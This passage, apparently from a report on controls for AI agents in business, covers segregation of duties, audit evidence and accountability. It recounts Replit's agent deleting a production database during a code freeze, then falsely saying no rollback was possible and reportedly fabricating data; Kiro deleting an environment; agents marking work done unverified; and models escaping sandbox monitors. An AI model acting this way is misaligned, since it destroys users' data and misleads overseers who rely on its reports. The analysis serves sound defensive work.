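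Tests and peer review can catch a bad change only if it passes through them. A developer's code normally waits in a release process while tests run and a colleague reads it. An agent with direct access to a live system can skip that process. In both of the following incidents, an agent acted directly on a live system.

### Replit's deletion of a production database

On 18 July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, wrote that Replit's coding agent had deleted his company's entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown". His posts, which LatestLY reproduced, are the main first-hand account. Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). Both the freeze and this requirement were evidently only instructions to the agent.

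The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, refers to permanent data loss, which conflicts with Lemkin's account. It also reports that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error. Someone who believed the agent might not have tried the rollback, so the people responsible for recovery need a way to check the backups without relying on what the agent tells them.

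Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that an agent in development had deleted data from the production (live) database and that this "should never be possible". Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also improved its rollback systems and was developing a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code.

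An agent that followed its instructions would not have deleted the database, and a gate outside the agent could have held the deletion until Lemkin approved it. But the most important cause was the agent's permission to delete the database, which it didn't need for its work. The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which much of the press coverage concentrated on, is poor evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it describes what happened.

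### Amazon's Kiro and the AWS disruption

According to unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes in mid-December 2025. They said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used. Amazon disputes much of this account, which was relayed by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

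In its public reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the interruption brief, without giving its length, and said it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

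The accounts agree more closely on permissions. Amazon said the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, according to The Stack. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* summarises the newspaper's report as saying that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes, but here had its operator's permissions. If so, the sign-off was a rule for using Kiro that the system it was changing did not enforce, and that system accepted the deletion because the engineer's role allowed it.

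Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A person with the same role would also have had permission to delete the environment, but that doesn't explain why it was deleted. According to the newspaper, the agent chose to delete it, and a senior employee said that engineers had let the AI "resolve an issue without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon sells Kiro and so has an interest in blaming the configuration, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous and outsiders can't check their claims.

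Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which suggests that the lack of review mattered as well as the broad role. A narrower role would have prevented this deletion, but engineers sometimes need broad access to repair a live system, and a review can still stop a destructive step in those cases. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies when the access is for an agent.

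## Segregation of duties: whether two agents count as two people

Amazon's new rule requires a peer to review access to production systems. A second engineer may notice something the first missed, but a second agent running on the same model might well miss it too. The company would then have approvals from two separate accounts, but they wouldn't be independent. How much that matters depends on what organisations expect from the second person.

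### Why two people are safer than one

Accountants separate the duties of initiating a transaction, authorising it, recording it, and holding the money or goods. An employee who can only initiate payments could invent a supplier, but someone else has to approve the invoice. An employee who only keeps the records could hide a theft but can't reach the money.

David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, built segregation of duties into the Clark–Wilson model in 1987. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises the payment. Anyone who could do all four could place an order with a fictitious company and pay for goods that never arrived.

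The model lets people change important data only through approved programs, and the computer keeps a list of permitted combinations:

$$(\text{user},\ \text{program},\ \text{data})$$

For the supplier file, the list might let one clerk run the program that enters new bank details and another clerk run the program that confirms them. The computer blocks any combination not on the list. Someone must certify that the list separates the duties, and whoever certifies a program may not run it.

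Segregation of duties works because the two parties usually fail independently. A dishonest clerk has to find a willing accomplice, and a colleague who refuses may report the attempt. A careless clerk's mistake gets through only if the colleague also misses it. Two employees are never fully independent, since they may share training or a manager, but they have separate memories, habits and reasons to fear dismissal. Organisations could therefore get most of the independence they needed by checking that the two names were different.

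### One agent with every duty

Software agents can defeat segregation without any conspiracy, most simply when one agent does everything. According to Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), an agent that coordinates a whole workflow can hold all four duties unless the design of the system prevents it. The invoice agent does:

| Duty | In the scheduled payment job | When the invoice agent pays Marlow |
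|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Rules written by the finance manager select the invoices | The agent picks Marlow's invoice after a general request |
| Authorising | The same rules approve small payments, and a manager approves large ones | The agent compares the documents and decides to pay |
| Recording | Two clerks enter and confirm bank details | The agent replaces the bank details |
| Holding the money | A treasury officer releases the file to the bank | The agent schedules the payment |

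No company would give a clerk the job described in the right-hand column. An agent can easily end up with it because someone adds each tool separately, and each is useful for clearing invoices. A periodic review of user accounts may not reveal the problem because, as Uniqus points out, such reviews don't by themselves show what an agent can do through its tools.

The agent may also produce the evidence that people use to check it. If it reconciles the bank statement and then drafts the memo explaining the reconciliation, a manager who reads only the memo is relying on the agent's account of its own work. Uniqus calls this the self-review problem.

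When an agent has too many duties, a company can mostly rely on established controls. It can remove the agent's permission to edit the supplier file, and hold payments until they receive a separate authorisation that the agent can neither give nor alter. Uniqus, which advises companies on such controls, recommends both.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden whole

Splitting duties among several agents may not be enough if they work in different business systems. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company with four agents. One closes sales in Salesforce, a second posts the revenue in Oracle, a third buys outside services for the customer through SAP, and a fourth updates commissions in Workday. Each agent has suitable permissions in its own system and passes every access review.

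Suppose a £100,000 sale seems to leave a margin of £20,000. The SAP agent then buys £17,000 of services to fulfil the contract, which reduces the margin to £3,000. Meanwhile, the Workday agent approves a £5,000 commission. The company loses £2,000 on the sale, even though all four agents did what they were set up to do.

In Acciarri and Sullivan's account, this went on for nine months before an internal audit found 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the margin. The conflict never appeared in any one system, so the checks inside each system could not detect it. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which sells advice on these controls, and they don't name the company, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens. Part of the problem predates agents. A commission plan based on revenue can overpay salespeople even when employees process every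 step, although one of those employees might have asked why a barely profitable deal was earning a bonus.

Acciarri and Sullivan recommend testing for conflicting duties across the whole transaction. *Bounded Agents* (2026) offers one way to write such tests, as rules that forbid particular combinations of permitted actions. In the areas the researchers examined, three to nine rules about pairs of actions were enough, plus up to eight more about longer combinations.

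The researchers tested the rules on 1,054 simulated attacks, all of which succeeded without them. A complete set of rules stopped every attempt to steal data, because stealing data requires both reading it and sending it out. It still let through 60% of the attacks that caused direct harm, which often need only one action. With an incomplete set, 40% of the attempted thefts succeeded, so the method depends on someone identifying the dangerous combinations beforehand.

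### Two agents and an information barrier

Banks also use information barriers to separate what their staff know. For example, advisers working on a takeover learn about it before the public does, and a barrier keeps that knowledge from the bank's traders. Kaptein and colleagues describe advisory and trading agents that together breach such a barrier, although each stays within its own permissions.

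An ordinary request could do this. Suppose the advisory agent has read that a client plans to bid for a company called Birch Foods, and it asks the trading agent how hard it would be to buy a large block of Birch shares. The trading agent is allowed to answer questions about the market, but it supports its answer with details of other clients' recent orders. The advisory agent now holds confidential information from both sides. The question may also have leaked information, because an unexpected inquiry about Birch from the advisory side hints at a deal.

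An adviser who knew about the barrier would probably not have asked a trader this question, and a trader might have refused to answer. The agents' permissions cover files and tools but not what the two may discuss. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that detecting the breach requires seeing both agents' steps, which the people responsible for only one agent would not see. A bank could check this combined history, block messages between the two agents, and route every request across the barrier through a compliance officer.

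Free communication between agents also weakens approvals. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an industry analysis warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. If the invoice agent can start a second agent, tell it what to look for and ask it to approve a payment, the second agent's approval is a weak check on the first.

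### How much a second reviewer catches

Suppose the company avoids that mistake and sets up the reviewing agent separately. The benefit then depends on which errors the reviewer misses. If the first agent makes an error in a share $e$ of payments, and the reviewer misses a share $m$ of those errors, the share of payments that go out wrong is

$$e \times m$$

Suppose the invoice agent makes errors on 5% of payments. An independent reviewer that misses 10% of those errors lets through wrong payments amounting to $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5\%$ of the total. A reviewer that shares the first agent's blind spots might miss 60% of the errors and let 3% through. On 2,000 payments a month, that is 10 wrong payments with the independent reviewer and 60 with the one that shares the agent's blind spots.

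An ordinary test might not show a difference between the two reviewers. If testers plant their own errors, such as a wrong total or a missing purchase order, both reviewers might catch 90% of them. In use, however, the reviewers face errors that the first agent failed to notice, and a similar model may have trouble catching those too. A company should therefore measure $m$ on mistakes the first agent actually made.

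### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

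A reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the first agent's will miss an error whenever both reach the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to mark another's work. The marking model overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

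$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

where $c_{\text{observed}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{expected}}$ is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. The full measure also takes into account how probable each model considers each answer.

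Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations on exam-style questions, and the models are now old. If the trend has continued, replacing both agents with better models would reduce $e$ but might increase $m$.

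Adding more reviewers seems to help surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts that into the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

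$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Keeping only one model per company did not make the votes more independent, and the three most similar pairs of models all came from different companies. Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth roughly twice as many independent votes as the model panel. Some of the "errors" are debatable because the questions were partly matters of opinion, but the model panel was also worth about two votes on a more clear-cut task.

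A majority vote is a poor model of segregation of duties, where one refusal is normally enough to stop a payment. In Kohli's results, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. A company that followed the stricter rule of acting only on unanimous answers would have sent more than two-thirds of the cases to a person and still accepted 29 wrong answers. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare.

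*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports shared errors in a specialised subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### A manager agent in a real shop

In *Project Vend* (2025), a real-world test, Anthropic let Claudius, an agent based on its Claude model, run a small shop for its staff. Claudius gave away too many goods and discounts, so in the second phase Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, that had to approve financial decisions.

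Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but customers still got money off because the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. When an engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead until a staff member told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

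Anthropic attributes the manager's weakness to both agents running on the same underlying model and sharing many blind spots. It also believes that training to be helpful made both too eager to please. The approval rate alone can't establish this, since some requests may have been reasonable. The shop also had no comparison group, and Anthropic changed models, tools and instructions during the trial. The onion contract is better evidence because both agents plainly missed the same problem.

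Other changes seem to have helped more than the manager. Anthropic required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also gave the design and ordering of branded merchandise to another agent, which did well, perhaps because the two had clearly separate jobs. Claudius never had access to a payment system, so it had to go to a person for every purchase.

### AI reviewers of AI-written code

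Programmers now often use one agent to write code and another to review it, which makes code a good place to look for the effect of a second agent. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems, then had each model review its own solutions and the other's. The reviewers could not run the code. Hidden tests determined whether each final program was correct:

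| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs considerably when it reviewed them, so a model can catch some of its own errors. Review by a different model didn't always help. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13 that had been correct. The experiment required reviewers to submit a final program, so they could rewrite programs as well as check them, and nobody reviewed their changes. Under segregation of duties, a reviewer could have sent a program back but not changed it.

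In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured how many errors reviewers found, but did not assess repairs. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and 150 errors were planted in them. Two reviews by Opus, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. This is the clearest evidence here for using different models, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

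The mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the errors. Song also matched findings to errors automatically, which may have undercounted the errors found by the same-model reviews, because many of those reviews were in English and the answer key was in Korean. More importantly, the errors were planted. Mistakes that a model makes without noticing could be harder for the same model to find, in which case the experiment would understate the advantage of using a different model.

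Favouritism appears to be a smaller problem than shared blind spots. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own code changes as more correct than identical changes attributed to other models. But *Style, Not Self* (2026) found only one clear case of self-preference among three models choosing between programs, and it disappeared once the researchers made the programs' style uniform. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found weak or no self-preference when models considered corrections to their own drafts that a program could verify.

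A reviewing agent's general leniency may matter more than favouritism. Three agents that reviewed 117 AI-written papers for *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) differed mainly in how strict they were overall. A company can counter favouritism by hiding who wrote the work, but this doesn't help catch an error that neither the writing model nor the reviewing model can recognise.

### Making the second check independent

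A reviewing agent from another developer is worth trying if it is at least as capable as the agent it reviews. The company could test each candidate on mistakes that the invoice agent made and people later discovered. This test would still somewhat overstate how well the candidates catch mistakes, because it leaves out the ones nobody has found.

Giving the second agent different information may be more valuable than using a different model. An agent that checks the payment against the altered supplier file will be misled just as a clerk would be, whichever company built the agent. It could catch the fraud by comparing the payment with the bank details on file before that morning and looking for a record of the phone call. Merely giving the reviewer less to read is a different change, and Song found no consistent improvement from withholding the original request from reviewers.

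Segregation of duties requires separate credentials, but they only show that two accounts took part. *ContextNest* (2026), a system that manages the documents agents rely on, prevents anyone from approving a version they wrote, and enforces this in the software that changes a document's status. Two copies of one model with different account names would satisfy the rule. If they shared an account, the logs would not show which copy had acted.

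Credentials are more useful when they also limit what each agent can do. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, an agent can grant permissions to agents it has created but never to itself. One arrangement lets one agent build a program but not run it, and a second agent run the program but not change it. The separation holds even if both agents use the same model, because neither can complete the job alone. It gives less protection against text that misleads both agents.

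L3M reserves some approvals for people, and there is a good case for doing the same with changes to bank details. A clerk can phone Marlow on the old number and learn something that isn't in the documents. The earlier experiments on approval suggest that a clerk who doesn't make that call may be a weak second party, particularly if the agent prepared everything the clerk reads.

Ordinary code can serve as the second party where the company can state the condition exactly. Jing built a system in which fixed rules outside the model determine whether each proposed action may run. Each approval can be used only once and covers only the exact file that the rules examined. In a test of 313 cases, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, partly because the system also confined the agent to a sandbox. The system wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

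Such a check won't share a model's blind spots, although its author may have left gaps in the rules. Suppose 40 of the invoice agent's 100 monthly errors are payments to accounts that no clerk has confirmed. A rule that blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts stops all 40, however convincing the emails were. The other 60 might include an invoice for damaged goods or a charge for work that nobody ordered. In those cases the documents agree, and only someone who knows what happened can tell that the company should not pay.

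## Audit: evidence from systems that may act differently each time

Ordinary code that blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts is also easy to audit, because a couple of test payments show how it will behave until someone changes the code or its data. If an agent checks the accounts instead, the auditor needs much more evidence.

### Why auditors test automated controls less

The PCAOB requires auditors to test both the design of a control and its operation. For example, a rule that clerks must phone a supplier before changing its bank details is well designed if following it would stop a fraudster. It operates effectively if the clerks follow it and have the authority and competence to do so.

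Auditors can test the operation in four ways. They can ask the clerks what they do (inquiry), watch one of them make a call (observation), read the call records for a sample of changed accounts (inspection), or confirm some of the new account numbers with the suppliers and compare the results (reperformance). According to XRB's *ISA (NZ) 330*, the New Zealand version of an international auditing standard, an observation is relevant only to the moment when the auditor makes it. A clerk who phones while an auditor is watching may skip the call on a busy afternoon, so the auditor needs a sample from across the year.

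Auditors can skip most of this work for automated controls because of what XRB calls the "inherent consistency of IT processing". They can expect an automated control to keep working the same way unless someone changes the application or its permanent data. PCAOB similarly permits benchmarking, in which an auditor relies on an earlier year's test, because fully automated controls generally don't break down because of human failure. XRB requires a fresh test at least every third year, while PCAOB lets the interval depend on the circumstances.

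### When an agent performs the control

Suppose the invoice agent, rather than fixed code, decides whether an invoice matches its purchase order and delivery record. The PCAOB considers a control suitable for benchmarking if the auditor can match it to a defined program, the program rarely changes, and reliable records show when the company last compiled it. The agent's matching rule isn't contained in a single program, because it depends on the model, the instructions and whatever the agent has read. The PCAOB also considers purchased software a good candidate for benchmarking when customers can't alter its code. Although customers can't alter a hosted model, its supplier can, and customers might not notice the change.

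Benchmarking would still be unsafe if nothing had changed, because the same agent can give different answers to the same question. The auditor has to treat the agent's check more like a clerk's and draw a sample. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below $p$ after finding no errors in $n$ randomly chosen cases, the auditor needs

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05$$

That means testing 59 cases to show an error rate below 5%, and 299 to show a rate below 1%. If one case is wrong, showing a rate below 5% takes 93 cases.

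Model updates can increase the number of cases an auditor has to test. XRB tells auditors to consider separately any substantially different controls used during the period. If the supplier replaced the model in May and again in September, and the auditor judged each version to be a different control, the 59 cases would become 177, with 59 for each of the three versions.

Agents also complicate reperformance. With fixed code, the auditor can rerun the program or work out the answer from the documents, and either method will expose a wrong decision that someone has recorded as right. Rerunning an agent shows only what it does now. Suppose an agent accepts a certain mismatched invoice in one run out of ten, and did so in March. A rerun has a 90% chance of rejecting the invoice, which might persuade the auditor that the control works. An auditor who compares the invoice with the purchase order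 will see that the March decision was wrong.

A company can reduce the sampling by letting the agent find the documents while ordinary code compares the amounts. The auditor can then benchmark the code and sample only the agent's work, checking, for example, whether it found the right delivery record.

AS 2201 also covers work that a company buys from an outside service. The auditor may use a report from the service's own auditor, after checking which period it covers and what has changed since. A similar report from a model supplier could show whether the model had changed during the year, but not how well the model handled this company's invoices.

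### Why a repeated run may differ

An agent may act differently each time partly because its model chooses words at random. Even at a temperature of zero, which removes that randomness, rounding can change the model's output because the order in which numbers are added affects the result. On most computers, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 to 0.3 first gives 0.6. A supplier's servers may add a model's numbers in a different order depending on what other requests they are handling. The difference rarely matters, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and that may change the agent's later steps.

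*MemCode* (2026), a study of agents' long-term memory, put the same 1,540 questions to a model six times at temperature zero. The totals differed by at most 13 correct answers. Two runs scored 1,200 and 1,199, yet one did better on questions about time and the other on open-ended questions. An overall score can therefore stay steady while individual answers change, so a steady score is not enough for an auditor who is investigating one payment.

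The data may also have changed by the time of the audit, with newer emails in the mailbox and different entries in the supplier file. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that slightly different results from a tool can change the steps an agent takes, even when the model makes no random choices.

In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent planned the analysis of the same document 30 times. The plans overlapped substantially but not completely, and the agent retrieved different papers on different runs. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, nobody can repeat its runs at all.

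Differences between runs can reverse a conclusion. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed 40 simulated data sets three times each and decided whether investment returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on which of three models the agent used. With a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed on 45% of the data sets with no pattern and 15% of those with a weak one, compared with the 25% expected if each run had tossed a coin.

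Agent runs are much more repeatable under laboratory conditions. *ContractBench* (2026) fixed the model versions, simulated the clock and controlled the randomness in the test environment. Every run gave the same result for 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs, and most of the remaining variation came from eight tasks. A company could get closer to this repeatability by saving every response from the agent's tools, so that an auditor can rerun a decision with the same inputs. This would also help engineers because, as Yagubyan notes, they need to reproduce a failure before they can find its cause.

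### Three records of one payment

Since an auditor often can't recreate a run, the records from the original run become more important. A log may mix together what the agent did, what the company had authorised and why the agent says it acted, but these come from different places:

| Record | Where it comes from | What it contains for Marlow's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The mailbox, supplier file and payment system | The agent opened an email, replaced the account number and scheduled £8,400 |
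| Authority | The company's rules, the assistant's request and the clerks' records | A request to clear overdue invoices, a rule requiring a phone call, and no record of a call |
| Stated reasons | Text written by the agent's model | "Updated the bank details provided by the supplier" |

An auditor can find the violation by comparing what the agent did with what it was authorized to do. The agent changed the account number although nobody had phoned Marlow, so the control failed, whatever the agent's reason. The reason matters more for choosing a fix, because a planted instruction needs a different fix from a badly worded prompt.

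COSO recommends keeping enough information to support an investigation, such as prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, its settings and any plugins. These records would help an auditor reconstruct how the agent was working. But the evidence of authority for a particular payment may be in another system, such as the clerks' call records, and the auditor then has to match it to the agent's records.

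### Stated reasons as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, but this text can leave out what caused the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. If an email swayed the invoice agent in the same way, the agent's written reasoning might mention only that the documents matched.

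Those models are now old, but newer ones give auditors more reason for caution. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes at most for earlier models. A model that can do this much without writing it down can make a complicated decision and leave little record of how it reached it.

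Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and did not report how often models omit content in ordinary use. The result shows that written reasoning can be incomplete, but not that agents routinely hide things.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties weakened faster than they had anticipated. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent, though they call their measures imperfect.

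Stated reasons still have some value. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) describes reading a model's reasoning as an opportunity to notice an intention to misbehave, while accepting that some misbehaviour will get through. An admission is more useful to an auditor than a reassurance. The auditor has a good lead if the agent writes that it is skipping the phone call to save time, but still needs the call record if the agent writes that somebody made the call. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards resembles inquiry, which under the PCAOB's standard is not enough by itself to conclude that a control is effective.

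### Decisions split across agents and sessions

Even accurate records may not show who or what made a decision. Solozobov distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets someone judge whether the decision was adequate. An organisation can have the first without the second even when no agent is involved. Suppose a fraud model gives a transaction a score of 0.72, and a rule sends scores of 0.75 or higher for review. The transaction passes and later proves fraudulent. An investigator needs the score, the threshold and the reasons for choosing it, but different teams may have logged them in different formats.

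Delegation between agents creates more records to join. If a sub-agent reports that Marlow's documents match and the invoice agent then schedules the payment, the sub-agent's log contains the comparison and the invoice agent's log contains a payment based on the sub-agent's answer. Neither log contains the whole decision. In April 2026 Solozobov called this "decision diffusion" and the accompanying scattering of records "evidence fragmentation".

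In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined 45 software engineering sessions with coding agents between April and October 2026, which contained 20,577 tool uses. Agents often reused files from earlier sessions, with a median gap of 8.8 days. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of the 24 linked pairs of sessions, whereas comparing the files' contents found all 24. An auditor tracing a delegated task would therefore do better to record a fingerprint of each document that agents hand over than to rely on timestamps.

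Short retention periods and small size limits also lose evidence. Nineteen of the sessions lasted more than 24 hours, and a tool that kept only two megabytes of each transcript would have lost 48.1% of the data. A log can also include changes that never happened. Of 3,548 file changes that agents requested, 40 never took effect, but a log of requests alone would still list them. This is a reason to get proof of the invoice agent's payments from the bank.

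Khan and Kumar K S estimate that 23.4% of episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent verification after the last edit. Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, 186 of them (57.8%) with no verification in between. The code may still have been correct. The corpus is small, the plausible range for the 23.4% runs from 17.1% to 35.7%, and the researchers also propose a system to address the problem. Still, the finding gives auditors a good reason to treat "done" in an agent's log as a claim that needs checking.

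### Logs that reveal tampering

Khan and Kumar K S's system stores agents' actions in a hash-chained log. Each entry includes a fingerprint computed from the new event and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new event, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, $\Vert$ joins the two, and $H$ is the hash function. If someone later changes the entry for Marlow's bank details, that entry's fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The log took up 20% of the space of the raw transcripts, and the prototype could check about 126,000 events per second, so storage and processing demands are a poor reason not to keep one.

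Someone who controls the whole log could change an old entry and recompute every later fingerprint. If the company sent the latest fingerprint to its auditor each evening, the auditor could detect the change because the recomputed chain would no longer include the fingerprint on file. This protects entries only after the agent's software has written them, and it can't recover an event that nobody logged.

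Detailed logs can expose sensitive information. Khan and Kumar K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in the raw records of 16 of the 45 sessions. Their log avoids this by storing only references to the content. An auditor can then prove that a file changed but can't read the instruction that led to the change, so the company would need to store the sensitive text separately, with tighter access controls.

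### COSO's guidance and tolerances for error

COSO advises organisations to treat the output of generative AI as a claim that needs validation. How much evidence they need depends on whether they rely on that output. If an AI system matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves the matches using only its output, the company is relying on the AI. The company is not relying on it if the person responsible for the control repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review. A company that relies on AI should keep the prompt, configuration and model version, justify its choice of sample and explain how it resolved any exceptions.

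This approach sensibly requires more evidence where people check less. But a reviewer might sign that they repeated a match when they barely looked at it, which would make the company appear less reliant on the agent than it is. An auditor should therefore repeat some of the matches independently.

COSO also suggests comparing outputs across independent models or with a fixed algorithm. Different models often make the same mistakes, so a fixed algorithm is the better check where one exists. In another of COSO's examples, an agent posts an accounting entry only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold. The auditor can benchmark the code that applies the threshold, but has to sample real entries to check whether high-confidence matches are correct.

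For systems whose output varies, COSO expects organisations to move from a single pass-or-fail test towards acceptable ranges on several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage. Auditing already allows for some deviation. PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly, and XRB tells auditors to compare the rate of deviations they find with the rate they expected.

But averages can hide serious faults. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in contracts. The AI was accurate on clean documents but much less so on scanned faxes. Suppose it is right for 99% of 900 clean contracts and 60% of 100 faxes. Its overall accuracy is 95.1%, which would satisfy a tolerance of 95% even though it gets 40% of the faxes wrong. The auditor needs a separate sample for each type of document. Fraud makes an average even less useful, because an attacker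 who finds an email that fools the agent can send it again.

COSO recommends continuous monitoring and periodic deeper reviews, because a gradual decline can be hard to notice from day to day. In the contracts case, quarterly monitoring revealed that a supplier's update to its text-recognition software had reduced accuracy. The team restored the old version within 24 hours, but the fault could have continued for up to three months before a quarterly check found it. The guidance illustrates its recommendations with short cases like this one and provides no measurements of how well the recommendations work.

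### What a complete log cannot prove

Suppose the company logs everything the invoice agent reads, writes and does, and nobody tampers with the log. An entry might read that a clerk phoned Marlow and confirmed the new account. The entry is proof that someone recorded this, but not that the person who answered worked for Marlow. If the warehouse and finance managers agreed over lunch to withhold a payment, the log won't contain the agreement that made the payment unauthorised. And a full record of the emails the agent read doesn't show which of them changed its decision.

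A reviewer may also have the evidence and fail to recognise it. In one AISI experiment, researchers asked models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

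A clean log is also weak evidence that the agent would resist fraud. The PCAOB does not let auditors infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts, because there may have been nothing for the control to catch. If no fraudster wrote to the company all year, the agent's log would look the same whether or not it would have acted on a fraudulent request. The auditor could run the agent in a copy of the company's systems, send it a range of false bank details, and count how often it changes the supplier file.

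## Accountability: who answers for an action nobody chose

An auditor can show that the invoice agent changed Marlow's bank details without a phone call, but someone still has to answer for it. Suppose a fraudster sent the email and the £8,400 is gone. The finance manager never told the agent to edit the supplier file, the assistant never mentioned bank details, and no developer wrote code that singles out Marlow. All three can truthfully say they did not choose to pay the new account.

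### Causing, being responsible, answering and being liable

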